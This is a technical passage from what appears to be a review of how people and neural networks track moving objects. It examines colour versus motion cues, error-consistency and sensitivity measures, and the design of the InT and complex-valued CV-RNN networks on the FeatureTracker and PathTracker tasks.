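A small fall can be misleading even in a network or person that tracks very well. Suppose an observer gives the right answer if either colour or motion works in a particular video, and guesses if neither does. Let c be the probability that colour works and m the probability that motion works, and suppose that these are independent. The observer is wrong only when both fail and the guess is wrong too, so

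accuracy = 1 − ½(1 − c)(1 − m).

In the table, each cue works in 90 per cent of smooth videos and in 20 per cent of videos where it is irregular.

| Videos | Colour works | Motion works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 90% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Irregular colours | 20% | 90% | 96% |
| Irregular paths | 90% | 20% | 96% |
| Both irregular | 20% | 20% | 68% |

Disturbing only colour or only motion lowers the observer's accuracy by just 3.5 points, because the observer can still use the other cue. Disturbing both removes that backup, and accuracy falls to 68 per cent, rather than the 92.5 per cent expected if the two losses simply added up. The small individual losses therefore understate how much the observer relies on these cues.

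An observer who could use only colour would fall from 95 to 60 per cent when colours became irregular. That is a loss of 35 points, ten times as large, from exactly the same damage to colour. If c′ is the probability that colour still works when it is irregular, the loss for the observer with both cues is

loss = ½(c − c′)(1 − m).

The loss in accuracy therefore depends on both how often motion fails and how much less reliable colour becomes. When m is 90 per cent, nine tenths of that loss of reliability has no effect on the answers.

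On this account, people's result could mean that they don't use colour at all, or that they use it regularly but can nearly always fall back on motion. Testing irregular colours alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Large falls in accuracy are more informative. In this example, irregular colours can lower accuracy by at most half of the share of videos in which motion fails, so a fall of 20 percentage points would mean that motion fails in at least 40 per cent of videos. Real networks may not combine cues so sensibly. Program C, an invented program that uses motion only when two dots have the same colour, fails when the dots swap colours, even though motion would have given the right answer. A large fall with irregular colours therefore shows that either motion failed or the network did not use it.

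#### Examples from image networks

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) includes an example with still images from the UrbanCars collection. A network has to identify the type of car in each picture, and both the background and a second object usually match that type. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 98.5 per cent on pictures like those it had trained on. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background did not match the car, and by 10.1 points when only the second object did not. When neither matched, it fell by 61.4 points, compared with 18.4 for the two separate drops added together.

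This left it at about 37 per cent, worse than guessing between the two types of car. The background and object both pointed to the wrong answer, whereas the cues in the invented example only became unhelpful. UrbanCars is therefore a harsher test than FeatureTracker's irregular videos. The network could still have used the car itself, because a ResNet-50 trained with the paper's own method lost 0.5 and 2.1 points from the separate changes and nothing when both were wrong. That method used a hand-written list of the shortcuts.

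Researchers have found similar backups inside networks by switching off parts of them. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models when a picture conflicts with what the model already knows. Some attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the input, push the model towards the answer it already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, switching off a group of 21 such heads changed many answers. For 85.5 per cent of these answers, switching off any one head alone was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3 per cent, so the amount of backup differs greatly between the two models.

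Switching off a single head still measurably reduced the model's preference for the answer it had already learned, even when its output stayed the same. A tracking network also produces a number before it answers yes or no, and a small shift in that number might reveal some use of colour that accuracy would not show.

Interfering with one cue may also change how much each cue matters. In a test on UrbanCars, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) found that correcting for one shortcut noticeably increased the influence of the other in 11.8 per cent of cases, although the increase was usually limited. People also seem to give more weight to position or appearance when it is more reliable. Someone who notices that the colours are erratic may watch the paths more closely, and would then lose less accuracy than someone who did not adjust.

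#### Making both cues irregular

Videos in which both colours and paths are irregular could help show whether colour and motion compensate for each other. Muzellec and colleagues plot the results for these videos with a line marking the sum of the differences for irregular colour alone and irregular motion alone, but they do not discuss the comparison in the text.

If making both colour and motion irregular lowers accuracy by much more than the sum of the separate losses, each cue was probably making up for the loss of the other. If accuracy falls by about the sum, the cues probably prevent different errors. A smaller fall is harder to interpret, because accuracy can't go far below 50 per cent on these videos unless a network is systematically wrong. For example, a network might score 85 per cent on smooth videos and lose 25 points with irregular colours and 20 with irregular paths. Subtracting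 both losses gives 40 per cent, but a network that could no longer track at all would still score about 50 per cent. The comparison is therefore most useful for people and for networks with small separate losses, such as those in the invented example.

### How colour can help people who track by motion

People tracked identical green squares less accurately than objects with varied colours and shapes, but irregular colours did not appear to reduce their accuracy. These results are compatible because identical green squares can't be told apart by colour at any time, while objects with irregular colours usually still differ from their neighbours, even though their final hues are hard to predict.

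Muzellec and colleagues suggest that people use appearance only where movement is ambiguous. If so, colour only has to distinguish objects for the few frames in which they cross. Suppose a target with a hue of 40 degrees meets a distractor with a hue of 110, and they are hard to separate for four steps. Each hue changes at its own speed of up to 5 degrees per step. Afterwards the target is between 40 and 60 degrees and the distractor between 110 and 130, so a viewer can still tell them apart easily. Over the whole clip, the target's hue could change by up to 155 degrees, but a viewer who has followed its path doesn't need to know its final hue.

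In their shorter paper, Muzellec and colleagues describe following the rate at which features change as a third way people track objects, alongside re-recognition and motion. Their evidence was the experiment with two striped discs in the same place, where position could not help. FeatureTracker's objects are in different places, and people apparently did not need regular colour changes to follow them. Perhaps people track objects by how their features change only when position cannot help.

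A more direct test would disturb colour only at the crossings. The target and a distractor could drift to the same hue just before they meet and return to different hues afterwards, keeping their usual colours and smooth paths for the rest of the video. In a comparison set, they would share a hue for the same length of time while far apart. If people use colour to tell which object is which after an ambiguous crossing, they should make more mistakes when the hues match at the crossing than when they match while the objects are far apart.

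## What does accuracy hide, and what else should be measured?

An accuracy score is the share of videos a viewer gets right, and it doesn't show which ones. Suppose two networks each get 80 of 100 videos right. One makes its mistakes when a distractor's hue comes close to the target's, and the other when the target crosses a distractor. A list of the mistakes would show that the networks track in different ways. Researchers can also separate wrong yeses from wrong noes, examine what a network's internal units respond to, and check that people and networks took the test on comparable terms.

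### Comparing mistakes video by video

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It is the agreement between two observers on which items they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements:

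κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a video if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If two people each get 80 of 100 videos right, they would by chance both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 videos, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Each person makes 20 mistakes, and they share 12 of them instead of the 4 expected by chance. κ would also be 0.5 if one person copied the other's result on half of the videos and judged the rest independently.

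κ can compare two programs only if both make mistakes. Suppose Program A follows two crossing dots by colour and Program B follows them by motion. Both score 100 per cent on ordinary crossings, so the expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. When the dots swap colours, Program A is always wrong and Program B is always right, so κ is 0, the same as for two unrelated observers.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to still images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, had a similar κ with people (0.066), and its mistakes closely matched those of ResNet-50 (0.711). So a recurrent design alone doesn't make a network's mistakes humanlike. Some newer image networks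 agree more with people, but *LAION-C* (2025) still reports values of only 0.15 to 0.45.

### Mistakes on the tracking tests

Muzellec and colleagues showed everyone in a group the same FeatureTracker clips so that they could compare mistakes clip by clip. Agreement between people, measured by κ, was generally above 0.5, so they tended to fail on the same videos. The CV-RNN's agreement with people fell within the human range on six of the eight versions of the test. InT agreed with people more than the CV-RNN did on familiar videos, but much less on the others. Most of the remaining networks failed on different videos from people.

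None of the eight versions has irregular colours or paths, so for those videos the only published comparison is the difference in accuracy.

For PathTracker, Linsley and colleagues recruited 90 new participants. Each practised on 8 clips, then judged 72 from one of three sets: 64 frames with 14 distractors, 64 frames with 25, or 128 frames with 14. InT matched human accuracy on all three sets, and its errors were extremely consistent with people's. Versions of InT with parts of the circuit removed sometimes scored slightly higher on the first set, but only the complete network accounted for most of the variation in people's decisions and errors on every set. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and InT use similar strategies.

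### Few videos and unequal scores

Each person saw only 20 or 30 FeatureTracker videos per condition, so a single video can change κ a lot. Two people who each get 24 of 30 videos right have a κ of 0.38 if three of their six mistakes are on the same videos, and 0.58 if four are.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed how to estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random trials from the results and recalculating κ. In their simulations, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Such intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so 30 trials would give an interval about 0.7 wide for a single pair of observers. Muzellec and colleagues averaged over many pairs, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes but can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which clips the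 whole group happened to see.

Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75 per cent and no higher than 90. People in the second FeatureTracker group scored 92 per cent on familiar videos. Someone with that accuracy would get every video in a set of 20 right about one time in five. κ between a perfect scorer and anyone who makes a mistake is 0, however similarly the two track objects.

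Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 image networks. People still agreed with one another more than with the networks, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain because each network's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Likewise, the broad contrast between people and most networks on FeatureTracker is more credible than any detailed ranking of the networks.

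A different problem is that κ can't be high when one observer is right much more often than the other. With unfamiliar colours, people were right on 84 per cent of videos and most networks on about 50 per cent. A person and a network with those accuracies can agree on at most 66 per cent of videos, and they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.32. Those networks therefore couldn't reach the human range, whichever videos they got wrong.

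The limit also applies to networks that do better than people. If a network gets 97 per cent of videos right and people get 82 per cent, κ can't exceed about 0.25. The CV-RNN was usually the network closest to people in accuracy, so its maximum possible κ was usually the highest. Part of its lead in error consistency may therefore come from its closer match to human accuracy.

### Shared mistakes without a shared strategy

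Two observers can also make the same mistakes for different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann cite Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two observers share a strategy.

Differences in difficulty between videos can make two viewers agree even if they track objects in different ways. Suppose 60 of 100 videos are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 40 are so hard that everyone guesses. Two viewers would each score about 80 per cent and agree on about 80 videos, giving a κ of 0.375.

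*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tests how vision models group the parts of an image, shows mathematically that κ measures how closely a model's mistakes follow the difficulty of each item for people. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a close match. SigLIP, an image network, was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its right answers and the share of people who got each item right was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

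The human range can be broad. In the same experiment, κ averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs formed by ten participants, but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A network compared with the average of several people may also score higher than one person compared with another, because averaging smooths out individual slips. A network in the human range could therefore still differ from people in ways the score doesn't show.

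In PathTracker, a viewer could extrapolate the target's movement through each crossing, or follow both objects after a crossing and check whether either ends in the blue square. Both methods should fail more often when there are many crossings, so people and InT could make similar mistakes even if they handle crossings differently.

Researchers could get more from error consistency by comparing each network with two simple programs, one that tracks only by colour and one that tracks only by motion. They would need videos on which the programs make different mistakes. A network that tracks by colour should then share more mistakes with the colour program than with the motion program.

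### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. In FeatureTracker, a hit is a yes when the target ends in the blue square, and a false alarm is a yes when a distractor ends there. A viewer who says yes more readily will have more hits and more false alarms without tracking any better.

Psychologists separate this leaning from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of video apart. The usual measure is

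d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(r) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share r of the values lie. A viewer who says yes equally often to both kinds of video has a d′ of 0. One with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2. The table gives the results for the first group of people.

| Test videos | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
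| Familiar colours and shapes | 82.4% | 19.1% | 1.80 |
| Unfamiliar colours | 94.5% | 27.5% | 2.20 |
| Unfamiliar shapes | 84.4% | 22.1% | 1.78 |
| Unfamiliar colours and shapes | 86.8% | 15.5% | 2.13 |

With unfamiliar colours, people said yes more readily, but they were also slightly better at telling videos where the right answer was yes from those where it was no. The new colours may not be the reason for the extra yeses, because false alarms were lowest when both colours and shapes were unfamiliar. Judging from the counts, each condition also seems to have had only about 15 videos where the right answer was no, so a few clips in which a distractor passed close to the target could have misled many people.

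Two people who both lean towards yes will share some mistakes for that reason alone. At the rates for unfamiliar colours, though, this shared bias would produce a κ of only about 0.09, too low to explain how well people agreed.

Muzellec and colleagues report hits and false alarms for people but only accuracy for networks. The omission matters most for the networks that scored close to chance on unfamiliar colours. Suppose a network outputs yes for 99 per cent of the videos where yes is correct and for 90 per cent of the others. Its accuracy is 54.5 per cent, but its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.04. An unbiased viewer with the same sensitivity would score about 70 per cent. Such a network can still partly tell the videos apart, but its cutoff for yes doesn't suit the new colours.

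Hits and false alarms could also help determine whether networks detect the new colours at all. A network that can't detect the objects might give the same answer to nearly every video, whereas one that follows the wrong object should answer yes to some and no to others.

### What a network's units respond to

All of these measures use only a network's answers. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) instead looked inside networks in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*. They examined units, each of which is the output of one learned filter. They distinguished static information, such as colour and texture, which is available in a single frame, from dynamic information, such as motion, which requires several frames.

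Kowal and colleagues used pairs of videos. The videos in a static pair show the same frames in the same painted style, but in a different order. Those in a dynamic pair show the same events in the same order, but in different painted styles. A unit carries static information if it responds similarly to both videos in static pairs, and dynamic information if it does so in dynamic pairs. The researchers labelled a unit static or dynamic if the correlation between its responses was above 0.5 for only that kind of pair, joint if it was above 0.5 for both, and residual if it was above 0.5 for neither.

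They also calculated an overall percentage for each layer. The table compares the last layers of two convolutional networks, SlowOnly and FastOnly. SlowOnly samples 8 widely spaced frames, while FastOnly samples 32 frames that are closer together. The Kinetics-400 dataset contains clips of human actions, and Diving48 contains clips of dives that differ in their twists and somersaults. Something-Something V2 shows simple actions with objects, and some of these actions differ only in direction.

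| Network and kind of information | Trained on Kinetics-400 | Trained on Diving48 | Trained on Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, static | 38.4% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| SlowOnly, dynamic | 21.4% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| FastOnly, static | 30.9% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| FastOnly, dynamic | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.5% |

The last column comes from *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), an extended version of the study. The first version had higher dynamic figures for Something-Something V2, at 28.2 per cent for SlowOnly and 31.6 per cent for FastOnly. In both versions, static information outweighs dynamic information except in FastOnly trained on Something-Something V2.

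These percentages are easy to misread. They don't mean that 21.4 per cent of SlowOnly's units respond to dynamic information. If S and D are the average correlations for static and dynamic pairs, the formula for the dynamic percentage is

dynamic share = e^D / (e^S + e^D + e),

where the last term stands for a pair of identical videos, with a correlation of 1. Even a layer with no correlation for dynamic pairs (D = 0) and a perfect one for static pairs (S = 1) would have a dynamic share of about 16 per cent. Working backwards from SlowOnly's figures for Kinetics-400 gives average correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic ones. When Kowal and colleagues sorted that layer's units individually, they found mainly static and joint units, and no purely dynamic ones.

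#### From units to reliance

A unit can carry information that the network hardly uses. In the extended study, Kowal and colleagues switched units off to test how much the network relied on them. In a network trained on Something-Something V2, removing the most dynamic 70 per cent of units lowered accuracy by about 5 per cent more than removing the most static 70 per cent.

They also introduced StaticDropout, a training method that repeatedly switches off units carrying static information. It raised the share of dynamic units in a network's last layer from 10.7 to 80.0 per cent, while accuracy on Something-Something V2 barely changed, from 54.18 to 54.01 per cent. Networks trained with StaticDropout were much worse at classifying videos with shuffled frames, so this test revealed an internal change that ordinary accuracy barely showed.

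The distinction between static and dynamic differs from the one between colour and motion. Repainting a video changes its colours and textures but leaves much of the objects' shape intact, which Kowal and colleagues acknowledge as a complication. A gradual change of hue also counts as dynamic, because it takes several frames to see. A network that follows FeatureTracker's objects by their changing colours could therefore have many dynamic units.

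FeatureTracker's separate rules for colour and position would allow a more suitable version of the method. Researchers could make some pairs of videos that differ only in the objects' colours and others that differ only in their paths. They could then switch off the units that respond to each difference to see whether the network needs them to track the target.

### Fair comparisons between people and networks

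A low score can mean that a viewer is unable to do a task, or that something about the test got in the way. Psychologists distinguish a viewer's performance, which is what it does in a test, from its competence, which is what it is able to do (Chaz Firestone, *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, 2020). The distinction matters less when people's accuracy only sets a target for machines to reach. As *Can you hear me now?* (2020) notes, other comparisons have the subtler aim of finding out which aspects of perception people and machines share, and an unfair test can make those comparisons misleading.

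In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) discuss an earlier object recognition experiment that had found a difference between people and machines. The difference disappeared when Funke and colleagues made the conditions more equal.

In FeatureTracker, people practised on 20 videos, with feedback after each, while networks trained on 100,000 videos and could go through them up to 200 times, for a total of 20 million viewings. This gave the networks a large advantage on familiar videos, but also far more opportunity to learn rules that work only on those videos. People are unlikely to learn from 20 videos that objects always have hues from one half of the colour wheel, and they had seen every colour throughout their lives. The "unfamiliar colours" in the test were therefore unfamiliar to most of the networks, but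 hardly to people.

People's steady accuracy with those colours doesn't show that they would have learned a better rule than the networks from the same experience. InT and the CV-RNN did better with a first layer trained on every hue, so their original scores understated what the rest of the network could do. The networks' failure therefore doesn't show that they can't track by motion.

Researchers also choose which results to keep. In the main PathTracker experiment, Linsley and colleagues excluded people who did badly during practice. They trained each network at several learning rates (the size of the adjustments it makes during training) and tested the best version. Both are reasonable ways to estimate competence, but excluding people removes failures caused by misunderstanding or inattention, while selecting the best version of a network removes unsuccessful training runs.

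People can also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to tracking. If someone who would otherwise be right 92 per cent of the time stops paying attention and guesses in one video out of ten, their accuracy falls to about 88 per cent. Showing people some clips twice would help to measure such lapses, because a person who lost concentration on one viewing should often get the clip right on the other.

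## What kind of network follows motion rather than colour?

The recurrent network InT came closest to people on PathTracker, and another recurrent network, the CV-RNN, came closest on FeatureTracker. The CV-RNN is InT with a different attention mechanism, but it was also trained on information that InT never received, so it is hard to tell from comparing them what the mechanism adds.

A recurrent design is not enough by itself. Linsley and colleagues also trained a standard recurrent network, the Conv-GRU, on 32-frame PathTracker videos. It had the same first and last layers as InT but scored no better than chance.

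### How InT compares each frame with its memory

InT (Index-and-Track) draws on models of brain circuits. At every position in the picture, the current frame feeds a set of inhibitory units, which feed a set of excitatory units. Both sets keep some of their activity from one frame to the next, and learned gates control how much. The excitatory units are the network's memory of the target. After the last frame, the network checks whether their activity overlaps with the blue square.

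A third set of units, called attention, controls how strongly this memory acts on the inhibitory units. At frame t, attention is

a[t] = σ(W_z ∗ z[t] + W_a ∗ e[t−1]).

Here z[t] is the input from the current frame, and e[t−1] is the activity of the excitatory units after the previous frame. W_z and W_a are learned weights, the symbol ∗ means that the network applies the same weights at every position, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

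The equation can detect motion because the memory is one frame behind the input. If an object has moved, its position differs between the two. Suppose, for simplicity, that each pixel has a single value of 0 or 1, with a weight of 3 for the input and −3 for the memory. A pixel that the object has just entered then has an attention of σ(3), or 0.95. A pixel it has just left has σ(−3), or 0.05, and one where nothing has changed has σ(0), or 0.5. The object has therefore moved from the low values towards the high ones, whatever it looks like.

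This calculation would pick out every moving object, so the network also has to carry the target's label from its old position to its new one. The excitatory and inhibitory units influence each other over areas of 5 by 5 pixels, so activity at one pixel can affect pixels up to 2 away in each direction. A PathTracker dot never moves more than 2 pixels between frames, so the label can move with the target without reaching most of the other dots. Linsley and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the learned connections to later work, so this explains how the circuit can track by motion, but not every step has been confirmed.

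### Following both objects after a crossing

To see what InT had learned, Linsley and colleagues mapped the positions where attention was more than one standard deviation above its average. Attention followed the target until the target crossed a distractor, then split and followed both objects. The network did not appear to extrapolate the target's path through the crossing.

A viewer can follow both objects after a crossing instead of deciding which one is the target, and this usually lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose the viewer follows the target and every distractor that crosses it, and answers yes if any of them ends in the blue square. The viewer gets every yes video right. In each no video, a randomly chosen distractor ends in the blue square. With 14 distractors and one crossing, the viewer wrongly answers yes in 1 of 14 no videos, and so scores about 96 per cent overall if half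 the videos are yes videos. After crossings with three different distractors, the score is still 89 per cent.

With a single distractor that crosses the target, however, this viewer follows everything on the screen, always answers yes and scores 50 per cent. Such videos would test whether InT, or a person, can also identify which object went which way after the crossing.

To test whether InT needs to attend to several objects, Linsley and colleagues made the attention values in each channel add up to 1 across the frame, so that more attention in one place left less for everywhere else. This version did worse on PathTracker than the convolutional networks and the TimeSformer. That supports their account, but the change also limits total attention. The original network can have a value near 1 at all 1,024 pixels, so the restricted version may have done worse partly because its attention was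 too weak.

They also removed the attention units and, in other versions, some of the operations through which excitation and inhibition affect each other. Some of these reduced networks did well on videos like those in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 25 distractors, and even more on 128-frame videos. The version that performed closest to the complete network no longer kept excitation and inhibition separate. Its attention spread over the frame instead of picking out individual dots. The full circuit therefore mattered more for coping with longer and more crowded videos than for learning the training task.

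### A motion circuit can still learn colour

InT's attention equation allows the network to use colour. In FeatureTracker, the input z describes each position with 32 numbers, which can include colour information, and the learned weights can favour some colours over others. PathTracker's dots are identical, so colour can't help distinguish them and training rewards only the use of motion, whereas FeatureTracker's training videos reward the use of both.

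After training on identical dots, InT tracked as well as people did, but after training on coloured objects it seems to have relied partly on colour. Evidently, a network with a circuit built for motion may still use colour, depending on the videos it was trained on.

### Magnitude and phase

Muzellec and colleagues suspected that networks failed on FeatureTracker because they could not keep information about an object's appearance separate from information about its position. To fix this, they proposed a complex-valued recurrent neural network (CV-RNN), which gives each attention unit two numbers instead of one.

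An ordinary unit has a single value, which might represent how much red there is at a certain place. A complex-valued unit can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its magnitude and whose direction, an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, is its phase. The magnitude is meant to represent what an object looks like, and the phase to indicate which object it is.

A network with one unit each for red, blue, square and diamond can't distinguish a picture of a red square and a blue diamond from one of a red diamond and a blue square, because both pictures activate all four units. This is a simple case of the binding problem, which is working out which features belong together. Phases can solve it. In the first picture, red and square might both have a phase of 0 degrees, and blue and diamond a phase of 180. In the second, red would share its phase with diamond instead.

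Phases also affect how a network's signals add up. Two arrows of length 1 make an arrow of length 2 if they point the same way, and cancel out if they point in opposite directions. *CORE* (2026), which uses phases to find objects in images, notes that this tends to align the features of one object and separate those of different objects.

### The two-frame shell game

Muzellec and colleagues first tested the idea on a task they call a shell game, which is unrelated to Liu and Lee's test for vision-language models. The first frame shows two small patches, each with one of three colours and one of four orientations. In the second frame, the patches are unchanged, have swapped one feature (colour or orientation), or have swapped both, which is equivalent to swapping places. The network has to classify which of the three happened.

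The researchers deliberately built a network that discards information about position, because later stages of the brain's visual system also represent position more coarsely. Its first layer maps features across the frame. The network then keeps only the strongest response to each feature, wherever it occurred, and passes it to a second layer of 12 units. With InT as the second layer, the network was right only 45 per cent of the time when objects changed position, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three answers. With the CV-RNN, it solved the game perfectly.

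Both networks learned only from the right answers, so extra supervision can't explain this difference. But the CV-RNN had another advantage. Its first layer gave every position a phase, and the next step kept the phase of the strongest response along with its magnitude. Some information about position therefore survived a step that erased it for InT. (The appendix describes these phases as random for each frame. They could reveal that two whole patches had changed places only if a position had the same phase in both frames, so the frames presumably shared one set.)

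The game shows that phase can carry information about position, but ordinary numbers might have worked equally well. A fairer comparison would use a version of InT that received the coordinates of each strongest response. The game also has no paths to follow, so it tests feature binding rather than motion integration.

### How the CV-RNN updates its attention

For FeatureTracker, the CV-RNN keeps InT's excitatory and inhibitory units and changes only the attention. It adds a complex-valued memory, φ, and updates it at every frame:

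z_c[t] = C_z ∗ z[t]

φ[t] = R ∗ (z_c[t] + φ[t−1])

a[t] = σ(N(|z_c[t] + C_e ∗ e[t−1] + φ[t]|))

In the first line, complex weights C_z turn the input into arrows. The second line adds these arrows to the phase memory from the previous frame, which activates the target's new position. Real-valued weights R then reduce activity at positions the target has left.

The third line adds the input, the excitatory memory and the phase memory, and takes the length of the resulting arrow. Three arrows of length 1 add up to 3 if they all agree, but only to 1 if one of them points the opposite way. Attention is therefore strongest where the phases match. A length is never negative, so σ alone would always give at least 0.5, and the step N first shifts the lengths so that they centre on zero. (Muzellec and colleagues print e[t] in the third line, but e[t] itself depends on a[t], and their derivation starts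 from e[t−1].)

The phases are computed from an input that includes colour, so these equations allow phase to depend on colour. Maps of the trained network's phases suggest that it partly does. The target usually kept a distinct phase as it moved when the colours were familiar, even if its shape was not, but with unfamiliar colours its phase jumped from one object to another between frames. Either the network could not detect the objects properly or it had assigned phases partly by colour. This is consistent with its accuracy in the test with unfamiliar colours, which was between that of the other networks and that of people.

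The phase maps also suggest how the network handles crossings. When a distractor covered the target, the units representing that distractor became less active. The CV-RNN was much more robust than the other models in this test, although distractors had never covered the target during training.

### The synchrony loss

The CV-RNN learned by reducing two measures of error. One was the usual error in its yes-or-no answers. The other, called the synchrony loss, compared its phases with a mask, a map that labels the pixels of a frame as target, distractor or background. The formula is

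L = ½ [(1/G) Σ V_g + (1/2G) |Σ e^(iθ_g)|²],

where G is the number of groups, here three, and each sum runs over the groups. V_g measures how much the phases vary within group g, from 0 if they are all equal to 1 if they cancel out. θ_g is the group's average phase, and e^(iθ_g) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in that direction.

The first sum rewards the network for giving the same phase to all pixels within each group (the target, the distractors and the background). The second rewards it for keeping the three groups' phases apart. If all three groups had the same uniform phase, the three arrows would add up to a length of 3, and the loss would be ½ × 9/6, or 0.75. If the groups instead had uniform phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the arrows would cancel and the loss would be zero.

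Muzellec and colleagues summed this loss over all frames, excluding the pixels of the red and blue squares. The loss doesn't require the target's phase to stay the same between frames, but the network learned to keep it similar.

The masks used to train the CV-RNN contain far more information than the yes-or-no answers, which were all that the networks it was compared with had. A 32-frame video has one answer but 32,768 pixels, nearly all of them labelled. More importantly, the masks identify the target after every crossing, so they gave the CV-RNN the solution to the correspondence problem in every frame during training.

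### Phase or extra supervision?

The CV-RNN's advantage over InT could come from its phases, the masks, the two combined, or its size. The CV-RNN has 171,580 adjustable values and InT has 108,214. Muzellec and colleagues ruled out size by testing a version of InT enlarged to 177,010 values, which still did significantly worse than the CV-RNN on the altered videos.

To separate the effects of phase and supervision, researchers would need to test both kinds of network with and without masks. Only three of the four combinations have published results.

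| Network | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units | InT, including the enlarged version | No published result |
| Complex-valued units | CV-RNN without the synchrony loss | Standard CV-RNN |

Without the synchrony loss, the CV-RNN did not learn to use phase properly for tracking. The network therefore needed the masks used in that loss to benefit from its complex-valued units. This test can't show whether the masks would also help a network without phases.

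In another ablation, Muzellec and colleagues gave the network new random phases at every frame, so it couldn't use phase to remember the target. They don't mention removing the synchrony loss, so the network presumably still learned from the masks, but it did not consistently reach human level. This suggests that masks alone are not enough, although the random phases also disturbed the network's attention at every frame and may have made it hard to learn anything from the masks. InT has no such disturbance, so it might make better use of them.

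The phases at the start of a video made less difference. A version whose starting phases came from a mask of the first frame did best in every condition, but the standard network, which started with random phases, did nearly as well. A version that learned its starting phases from the first frame also did well in most conditions, but not with unfamiliar colours.

The missing control is InT trained with the same masks. Researchers could give InT and the 3D convolutional networks an extra output that labels each pixel as target, distractor or background, and train it alongside the yes-or-no answer. If InT then did as well as the CV-RNN with unfamiliar colours, the masks would explain the CV-RNN's advantage. If InT stayed close to chance, the case that phase explains the advantage would be much stronger.

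Training with masks could plausibly change what a network learns, whether or not the network uses phase. A network trained only on answers could answer by comparing the target's first and last hues. A network trained with masks makes errors if it loses the target in any frame, so it has to track the target continuously. It could still do this by matching hues from one frame to the next.

A second control would use masks that label all the objects alike, including the target. These would help a network separate objects from the background but not teach it to follow one of them. Comparing the two kinds of mask would show whether the benefit comes from better detection or better tracking. The CV-RNN's humanlike results include a smaller loss of accuracy with irregular colours than with irregular paths. Until someone runs these controls, those results are evidence only for the combination of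 phase and masks.

### Later networks that use phase

Two later image networks from overlapping teams provide some of the missing evidence, although neither does FeatureTracker's task. *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) introduced KomplexNet, which identifies two handwritten digits in the same picture. Its phases influence one another according to the Kuramoto model, which describes mathematically how oscillators such as metronomes synchronise. KomplexNet was 10 to 15 per cent more accurate than a similar network with ordinary units when digits overlapped or the picture was noisy. But only KomplexNet learned from masks, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the CV-RNN and InT.

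A test with moving digits avoids the problem. In each video, two digits drift together, overlap by up to a quarter of their area and move apart again. Around the point of greatest overlap, KomplexNet was more accurate when it carried its phases from frame to frame than when it processed each frame separately. Both versions had the same training, so the masks can't explain the difference. The network seems to have kept the digits separate by using phases from before they overlapped. When the digits were far apart, though, processing each frame separately worked better, probably because the phases had several steps to settle on each frame.

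*GASPnet* (Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues, 2025) describes the second network. In its main test with pairs of digits, a signal between two layers doubles in strength if their phases match and disappears if they are opposite. In separate tests, removing this effect and removing the synchrony loss each lowered accuracy on noisy pictures.

The first change is more informative. It stops phase from affecting the network's answers, but the synchrony loss can still shape the rest of the network, because the phases depend on the network's other activity. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests phase contributes something beyond the masks. Alamia and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the network after the change. If they didn't, accuracy may have dropped only because they removed something the network had learned to depend on.

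Other researchers have used synchronisation for different purposes. *Phasor Agents* (2026) reports that AKOrN, a network that replaces standard units with Kuramoto oscillators, has shown benefits in finding objects, resisting deliberately misleading inputs and reasoning. In *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026), a network of spiking units separates a ring from a square by making the units for each shape fire in turn. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) replaces a transformer's attention with a synchronisation step, and *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds such a step into a language model.

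*OrthoRF* (2026) points out a limitation of leading synchrony-based networks, which spread their representations over many units instead of storing each object in a separate slot, as some other designs do. This may matter little in FeatureTracker, which needs only one phase for the target and another for all the distractors. It could matter more in a task that requires a network to follow several targets and tell them apart.

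### Do brains bind features by synchrony?

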